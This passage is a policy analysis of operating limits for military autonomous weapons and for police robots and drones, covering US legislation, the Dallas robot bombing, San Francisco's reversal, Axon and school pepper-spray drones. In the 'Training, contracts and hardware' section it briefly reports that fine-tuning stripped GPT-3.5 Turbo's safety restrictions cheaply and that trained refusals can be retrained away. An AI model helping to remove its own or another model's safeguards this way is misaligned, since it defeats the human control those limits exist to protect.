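Companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies can lose their contracts. An agency may grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. By comparison, the Directive sets no time limit on a waiver that lets an autonomous weapon skip senior review.

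The administration argues that earlier policies slowed adoption and left the forces dependent on single vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give them the most advanced and reliable AI while ensuring responsible use and clear accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed. The privacy group EPIC is much more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the memorandum replaced a Biden-era policy that came with a framework prohibiting some uses and setting minimum practices for risky ones. The new memorandum gave agencies 90 days to write a governance policy, but did not itself prohibit particular weapons or require a person to approve a strike.

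### The Senate's rule on human responsibility

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write "appropriate" human judgment into law. It would also require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons and military AI so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association.

 

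The same draft would ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association says the text comes mainly from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly.

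Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines the central phrase as the ability of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency". That person must be able to understand the weapon's situation, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law.

The duties that follow are weaker than the definition. Designers must let people supervise and stop the weapon "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build an interceptor with no abort command and then argue that stopping it was not appropriate given its design. The Coons–Reed bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) is firmer because it would have operators keep a means to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

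Kelly's bill would also require the Pentagon's test office to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision, and to retest it after significant software updates. This requirement would not apply to the depot's supervised battery, and another clause protects systems that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

The Senate provision would stop a new Directive from dropping human judgment altogether, but the Pentagon would still have wide freedom to decide how much was appropriate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore probably overstate the provision's effect when they write that it would effectively override the memorandum's rewrite of the Directive by blocking the removal of people from the kill chain.

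The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 in June. Kelly voted against it, citing its cost and the administration's lack of transparency over the war with Iran. The House draft was much less detailed, according to Basumallik and colleagues. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy, but called for procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating each use of force. A list of names would be easier to check than an "appropriate" level of judgment. The Senate draft did not directly address the urgent-need waiver, leaving it unclear whether the waiver would survive.

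The provision is not yet law. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The text's titles on procurement and research include standards for autonomous defences against small drones, but not the Senate's rule on human responsibility. Negotiators may still have kept the rule elsewhere, because Congress put last year's main AI provisions in later titles.

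### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has not yet changed who may set a weapon's limits. Its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy. A new command of this kind needs legislation. Vincent reported that a memo of 30 November told officials to consult Congress by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

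Delegation can only move existing powers, but Hegseth could still make a large difference by moving decisions about buying, testing or changing drones to officers whose main task is to field them quickly. The Senate's draft would create a robotics command, and PolicyRisk reports that its commander would become the main operational test authority for autonomous systems. That would bring together people who understand the weapons, but it would also let the organisation that wants a weapon judge whether it works. Any law creating the command should leave approval of looser limits, and the final judgment on tests, with someone outside it.

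### Training, contracts and hardware

How hard a limit is to remove depends on who wants to remove it. A soldier who types requests into a language model may be unable to overcome a trained refusal, as government users of Claude apparently found. Someone who can retrain the model can remove the refusal much more easily. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), removed safety restrictions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have improved their protections since then, but an army that holds a full copy of a model can keep trying indefinitely.

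Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), is a plan for limits of this kind. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and fail a task rather than work around the rules. At the depot, the system would therefore have to miss an interception rather than cross the line. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but provides no evidence that they will.

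Even developers find it hard to verify a limit trained into a model, because tests cover only some of the situations the model may meet. Customers usually know less than the developer. Congress has ordered a Pentagon team to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the definition of a major system covers only those with at least 500 users a year. Software used by a few dozen people at a depot could fall outside it, even if its mistakes would be dangerous.

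A contract is easier to read but does not physically stop anything. Both parties can amend it, and the customer can end it and buy elsewhere. Lawyers and courts can establish what it permits, but someone also has to find out how the customer used the product. A supplier that hosts its model may have records of that use. If the model runs on a classified network, the supplier may have none, and an independent inspector with a security clearance would have to check.

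Hardware limits are the hardest kind for software or a remote intruder to change. Suppose an army owns 500 interceptors, each with only enough charge to fly about 2 km. If fitting a larger power pack takes 15 minutes, refitting all of them would take 125 hours of work. An inspector could find the new packs by opening a sample of the interceptors. But if the boundary were set in software, one new mission file could move it for all 500 within minutes.

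The army that owns the interceptors can still do the 125 hours of work, retrain the model or replace the supplier. None of these limits can bind a government that has decided to remove it, so the best protection is to make removing a limit slow and visible. An army could require two signatures from different commands, keep a log that neither command can edit, and send Congress a notice before a looser limit takes effect. In an emergency, the notice could follow within a day, and the looser limit could expire after a week unless somebody approved it again.

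## Police robots and drones

The law gives police much less freedom to use force than it gives soldiers, so a police department cannot copy an army's operating limits unchanged. A soldier may normally attack enemy soldiers who are asleep or driving away from the fighting, but a police officer who shot a sleeping murder suspect would probably be committing murder.

### When police may use force

Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), police must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and keep any force proportionate to the offence and their lawful aim. They may fire at people only to meet a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may shoot to kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must identify themselves and give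 a warning, unless that would be dangerous or pointless.

These principles do not bind governments as a treaty would. In the 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, UN investigator Heyns argued for a concerted effort to bring national laws on police use of force into line with international standards.

American constitutional law is looser. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that force is lawful if a reasonable officer on the scene would have considered it reasonable, which is easier to satisfy than a test of last resort. Under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. The phrase "on the scene" is hard to apply to a drone pilot in a control room 5 km away, who sees less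 than an officer on the street but is in no danger. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, observes that a robot does not have to fear for its life. A remote pilot therefore cannot plead self-defence and has to show that somebody else was at risk.

The most useful limit on military weapons is a limit on target type. Under these rules, it cannot establish that police force is lawful. The depot's battery may fire at any object that matches its profile of an attack drone, but there is no profile of a person whom police may attack on sight. "Person holding a gun" would include a shopkeeper who has just stopped a robbery, an off-duty officer and a robber who is about to surrender. Whether police may use force depends on what the person is doing at that moment and whether anything milder would work. A limit on target type can still prohibit force against some people, such as children.

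*United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) defines an imminent threat as one that officers reasonably expect to arise within a split second or, at most, several seconds. It also states that police work places special constraints on using force remotely, partly because distance makes it harder to assess a situation and resolve it without violence.

### The Dallas robot

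On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. Negotiators talked to him by telephone for several hours. According to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), police chief David Brown then asked his team for ideas. The team attached a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and detonated it within a few feet of Johnson. It was the first time American police had killed anyone with a robot.

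People made all the important decisions when Dallas police used a robot to carry out a bomb attack. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) reported that officers operated the robot by remote control. The police chief approved the attack. The general law on deadly force applied, but the team improvised the method that day.

Brown said negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the continuing threat, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018). Johnson had told negotiators he wanted to kill more people. But if officers had contained him and nobody was within his reach, they could perhaps have kept waiting. The robot strengthens this objection, because police often justify acting quickly by citing the danger to officers who have to approach a gunman, and here nobody had to.

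In January 2018, a grand jury declined to charge the officers, but its decision did not settle whether the bomb was the last resort. The authorities withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, which outsiders would need to judge how close Johnson was to shooting again.

### San Francisco's approval and reversal

A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to list their military equipment and what they use it for (Symon, 2022, *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots*). Elected bodies must approve the resulting policies, so San Francisco's supervisors had to vote publicly on whether police could use the city's remote-controlled robots to kill.

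San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy allowing police to use lethal robots by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) called them a last resort for extreme circumstances. Only certain officers could have deployed them, and only after exhausting all other ways to de-escalate, according to IoT World Today's *San Francisco Reverses Killer Robot Ruling*.

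A week later, after protests, the San Francisco supervisors barred police robots from using deadly force for now and sent the question back to a committee. The Associated Press's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reported that the vote was unanimous.

The abandoned policy mostly restated the legal test and restricted who could apply it. It would have been stronger if it had required a record, before each use, of the alternatives officers had tried. The ban that replaced it also has gaps. EFF, a digital rights group, wants such bans to apply to both drones and robots, and to prohibit pepper spray, rubber bullets and stun weapons as well as deadly force.

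### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial in which police would use a Taser drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. Drones would sit in school ceilings inside cases resembling smoke detectors, and a trained pilot would fly them remotely (Barrett, 2022). The ethics board's members said AI-powered surveillance would activate the drones. Software would therefore have helped determine when an armed drone appeared in a school, even though a person would have flown it.

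Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June, and the company halted its Taser drone project. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had argued that the drone could save lives and that the public needed to discuss the idea, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The board could only advise, so Axon had been free to ignore its vote, and the resignations and bad publicity had more effect.

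Axon stayed in the drone business and later bought a military drone maker, The Markup (2023) reported. In November 2026 it agreed a $1.2 billion deal to become the only distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to Roebuck (2026). Police departments send these drones to emergency calls. Axon, which sells the drones, says they have cut response times to priority calls by up to 65 per cent, but a typical department may gain less.

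Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said earlier in 2026 that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones. EFF took this to mean that Skydio would not restrict what any customer does. That is a broad reading of an answer about the military, but whether a police department's drones stay unarmed should not depend only on a supplier's current preference.

### Drones against school shooters

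Some schools are now adopting a similar idea. Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, sells a system called Campus Guardian Angel, whose drones can fly through corridors, smash windows and pepper-spray a gunman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted at least nine schools due to have them this year: five in Georgia, three in Florida and one in Colorado. Georgia's legislature budgeted $550,000 for its five, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*. Deltona High School in Florida, which has 1,700 students, planned to install 39 drones (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*).

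In schools testing nonlethal drones against active shooters, a staff member raises the alarm with an app or panic button, and the company's remote pilots then fly the drones, according to Campus Security Today's *Schools Test Nonlethal Drones to Counter Active Shooters* (2026). The person who decides to spray somebody is therefore a contractor, not a police officer. State self-defence law and the school's contract presumably apply, but police rules on force may not.

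Pepper-spraying someone who is shooting children is proportionate, since police could lawfully kill that person. The legal difficulty is the risk of mistakes and of harm to bystanders. UN Human Rights advises against using chemical irritants in enclosed spaces that lack adequate ventilation or a usable exit, and a classroom in lockdown could be such a space. EFF also worries that a gunman might shoot at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it.

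False alarms could easily outnumber attacks. Suppose staff raise 200 false alarms for every real attack, and the pilots spray one person in every 50 false alarms. They would then spray four innocent people for every real attack. Many parents might accept that if the drones reliably stopped attackers, because the effects of pepper spray usually wear off within hours. But nobody has shown that the drones do this. EFF notes that the demonstrations online mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins in controlled conditions.

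### American rules on arming police machines

EFF analyst Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many lawmakers and residents were realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. This is too strong. Some laws exist, but they leave large gaps.

| Where | Rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | Nobody may fly a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it | It does not cover ground robots |
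| Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont and Wisconsin | Nobody may use an armed drone | The same |
| Maine and Virginia | Police may not use armed drones | The same |
| North Dakota | Police may arm drones only with less-lethal weapons | Stun guns, rubber bullets and tear gas are allowed |
| San Francisco | Police may not use robots for deadly force | Less-lethal weapons are allowed |

The state entries come from a 2017 list in TheBlaze, which cited the National Conference of State Legislatures, so a department would need to check whether its state has since changed the law. The federal rule, which dates from 2018, defines a dangerous weapon as one readily capable of causing death or serious injury, so it is debatable whether the rule covers pepper spray. The FAA generally does not regulate flights inside buildings, where the school drones would operate.

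None of the drone laws would have stopped the Dallas police, because their robot travelled on wheels. Attempts to extend the rules to ground robots have had little success. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York bill that exempted police and a Montana proposal that applied to them. A Massachusetts bill backed by the robot maker Boston Dynamics failed in the 2023–24 session, according to Governing.

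The Policing Project's *Police Robots*, a set of model rules from a centre at New York University's law school, covers both ground robots and drones. It proposes a moratorium on using either to apply force. Police could not arm a robot against people, use it in a way reasonably likely to injure anyone, or physically threaten anyone with it. The last two rules matter because an unarmed drone can still ram someone.

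Ordinary flight rules do more to restrict unarmed drones. Small drones must normally stay below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and within sight of the pilot or an observer, but police can get permission to fly beyond these limits. The rules mainly protect other aircraft and people on the ground, and do not determine whom police may follow or for how long.

Some departments set such limits themselves. According to Police Magazine, police in Montgomery County, Maryland, told state lawmakers that they send drones only to emergency calls where safety is at issue and a suspect is present. This limit can be broad. The department's flight records include responses to assaults in progress and to children playing hockey on ice that might be thin.

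### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems but covers many police uses of AI. People must be able to understand and override the output of any system the Act classes as high-risk, and to stop the system. The people who oversee these systems must also be aware of automation bias.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and immigration authorities from this requirement where it considers the second check disproportionate. People who could be detained because of a false match may therefore have less protection than people misidentified by a shop.

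Since February 2025 the Act has also banned police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, with exceptions for serious cases such as a search for a kidnapped child or an imminent threat to life. Police normally need a judge or an independent authority to approve each use beforehand, and national law must permit it.

The oversight duties for high-risk systems, including the two-person check, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, so a police force needs to check the current date before relying on them.

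These rules would cover a drone that identifies a suspect by face, but probably not one that follows a moving figure without identifying anyone, although the person being followed might find it just as intrusive. The Act also sets no test for when a police machine may use force.

### A design for an unarmed drone

Suppose a town's police want an unarmed 2 kg drone that can fly to an emergency, follow a person, light up the area and broadcast messages over a loudspeaker. The settings below are invented, but engineers could test each one.

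| Subject | Operating limit |
|---|---|
| Place | Within 500 metres of the reported incident, or 2 km after an officer approves following someone |
| Height | 30 to 50 metres while near people, and never above 120 metres |
| Distance | At least 25 metres to one side of anyone it follows |
| Speed | No more than 7 metres per second while following |
| Duration | 15 minutes at an incident, and five minutes for each approval to follow |
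| Light and sound | A steady light with no strobe, and no more than 110 decibels measured 1 metre from the loudspeaker |
| Data | No face recognition, no recording on the way there or back, and deletion after 30 days unless the video is evidence |
| Lost link | Stop recording and return to base |

The distance limit protects people if the drone fails. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power at 50 metres takes 3.2 seconds to fall. At 7 metres per second it travels another 22 metres in that time, so a gap of 25 metres should prevent it from hitting the person it is following. It could still hit someone else, so the pilot should avoid flying over crowds. The speed limit means a fast runner could escape, but that is usually better than a 2 kg drone falling on a pedestrian.

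The same distance makes the loudspeaker safer. UN Human Rights recommends a maximum volume and a minimum range for acoustic warning devices. At the closest permitted position, 30 metres up and 25 metres to the side, the drone is 39 metres from the person, who hears about 78 decibels. That is loud but should not damage hearing. The strobe is left out because flashing light can trigger seizures in some people with epilepsy. The pilot should also keep the beam off drivers.

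A drone that stays inside its permitted flight area can still film places far outside it. From 50 metres up, a camera pointing 5 degrees below the horizon is aimed at ground about 570 metres away. At 10 degrees, the distance is about 280 metres. A runtime monitor could therefore stop the camera from tilting any higher than 10 degrees below the horizon. This works over flat ground, but near a tower block the tilted camera may still film through the lower windows of people's homes.

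Police should need separate authorisation to follow someone with a drone. The rule could define following as keeping a particular person in view for more than 20 seconds, by moving the drone or turning the camera. A named officer other than the pilot must then approve it, after seeing the live picture and recording a reason to suspect violence or serious danger to somebody. Walking away from a drone would not be a sufficient reason. This test is stricter than the one for sending the drone, so permission to check on children on thin ice would not allow the pilot to follow one of them home.

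The officer has much more time to decide than the depot's duty officer. Someone running at 5 metres per second covers 100 metres in 20 seconds and will often still be in view of a drone 50 metres up. If nobody approves in time, the system should treat that as a refusal and turn the camera away. Police may lose a suspect that way, but they can look for them again later.

The person being followed may also fail to respond because they are deaf, ill or unable to understand the language the officer is speaking over the loudspeaker. Failure to respond to a drone should never by itself justify force.

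### Keeping weapons off it

Departments adapt equipment in emergencies, as Dallas did with its bomb-disposal robot. In June 2026, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to a drone and used it to lift a knife from a barricaded man's hand, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). This probably made everyone safer, but deputies could attach something dangerous to a drone in the same way.

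The manufacturer can make it harder to attach a weapon to the drone. The drone could have a smooth, sealed body with no mounting points, release hook or external power socket. It could also measure the power it uses to hover, and land immediately if this shows that it is more than 100 grams too heavy. A pound of C-4 (454 grams) or a handgun would fail this check. A small can of pepper spray might pass, so supervisors would still need to inspect the drones and ban attachments. The monitor would also have to enforce the 25-metre gap, because a sealed body does not prevent ramming.

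These measures would also stop the drone from carrying a magnet, a defibrillator or a telephone for negotiations. A department could keep a separate drone for such deliveries and record every load.

### What a stun device would change

If the department now wanted to add a Taser, the drone would have to come much closer than 25 metres, because stun darts reach about 8 to 14 metres, depending on the model. The drone could fall on the person, who might also grab it or shoot at it. Even following somebody could become a threat of force, which the Policing Project's model rules would forbid.

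The pilot would also have to check for dangers that a camera shows poorly. UN Human Rights warns against stunning people near flammable liquids or vapour, or in high places where they cannot break their fall. An officer on the ground might smell petrol that a remote pilot would not notice. The risk of serious injury or death is higher for people who have heart disease or certain drugs in their system, though an officer on the ground could not see a heart condition either. Darts may penetrate further into children and slender adults.

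A more basic problem is that officers still need to be nearby when the drone shocks someone. Many stun weapons cut off automatically after five seconds, and officers are supposed to handcuff the person in that time. An officer running at 5 metres per second can cover 25 metres in five seconds, not counting reaction time. If the nearest officer is further away, the person may get up again, and the pilot will be tempted to give another shock, although UN Human Rights advises avoiding repeated shocks where possible. Officers would therefore have to wait within about 25 metres, which is outside the reach of a knife but well within range of a gun, so the drone protects them less than it first appears to.

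Requiring a second officer to approve a shot can make a remotely piloted weapon too slow to stop a sudden attack. A man with a knife running at 5 metres per second reaches a bystander 15 metres away in three seconds. If the video is delayed by 0.3 seconds and the pilot needs 1.5 seconds to recognise the attack and fire, the pilot can act in time, after 1.8 seconds. If a second officer takes another three seconds to agree, the pilot can't fire until 4.8 seconds have passed, after the man has reached the bystander.

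If a supervisor approves the shot ten minutes earlier, while the man is standing alone in a garage, no threat is imminent and the police can still wait. The supervisor would be approving force for a situation that has not yet arisen, and the man may drop the knife before the shot is fired.

The best arrangement would probably be for the supervisor to unlock the stun device for 60 seconds and for the pilot to fire only on seeing an imminent threat that nothing milder could stop. Unlocking the device would not legally justify firing it. It would only let the supervisor prevent a shock by refusing, just as the operating limits prevent a second shock or any shock near a roof edge.

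Such a scheme could meet the legal test in a few cases, provided that the drone is already within range, the pilot can see clearly, and officers are close enough to help. Even then, the shock must be justified by the facts at the moment of firing, however many people approved it earlier. A drone that fired by itself would be much less likely to meet the test, because software might recognise a knife and measure the distance to a bystander but could not reliably judge whether the man would respond to a few more words.

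### Does distance reduce force?

The best argument for remote machines is that they keep officers out of danger, which gives them time to wait. An officer facing a man with a knife in a narrow corridor may have to shoot within seconds, while a drone pilot can watch him for an hour. UN Human Rights asks police to delay contact when that makes violence less likely and puts nobody at risk. Montgomery County's police commander said that live drone video had helped officers avoid at least one confrontation with an armed suspect.

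The Sacramento case is even clearer. Deputies feared that the man in the garage was lying in wait for them. Using the drone's camera and magnet, they found that he was barely conscious. He was treated only for a minor bite from the police dog that helped arrest him. If the deputies had gone in expecting an ambush, they might have shot him.

But neither drone had a weapon. The extra time came from sending a machine instead of a person, and a Taser would not have added to it. Arming the machine helps mainly when waiting is impossible, as when a gunman is already killing people, and in those cases the pilot has no more time than anyone else.

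Supporters of police robots and drones have a stronger argument in emergencies. The Policing Project acknowledges that a robot with a less-lethal weapon might let police end an incident without using guns. If the nearest officer is three minutes away from a school shooter, even an unreliable drone could be better than nothing.

Opponents such as the ACLU, a civil liberties group, answer that using force from a distance may become too easy. The Policing Project adds that a person may seem less human on a screen, and that weapons can misfire or be taken over by hackers. EFF could not tell from demonstrations whether the school drones let a pilot see what is behind the drone, so the pilot might not notice people in a gunman's line of fire.

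Both sides could be right about different incidents. Suppose armed drones replaced four police shootings a year in one state, but officers also used them in 80 incidents that they would otherwise have settled by talking. The drones might save several lives while increasing the number of people hurt by police. A trial that counted only the shootings avoided would seem successful but miss the added injuries. The Policing Project wants a task force to study these effects before any moratorium ends, which seems sensible, since there is almost no evidence from real use. It notes that American police have not killed anyone with a robot since Dallas.

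Wider use is harder to study in a trial because it may come years later. EFF points to Predator drones, originally military aircraft, that flew over protests, and to a police drone that flew close to an activist's window. In 2017 a Connecticut committee approved a bill that would have let police put deadly weapons on drones. One supporter described the circumstances as very limited, but his examples ranged from a gunman on a campus to a kidnapping in which police might shoot out a tyre.

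A ban on buying armed machines would prevent most of this, but it would also leave police without one in a situation like the one in Dallas. They might then improvise again, without training or tested equipment. A city that accepts this risk should still decide beforehand who may approve an improvised attack and what that person must record, including why the police could not keep waiting.
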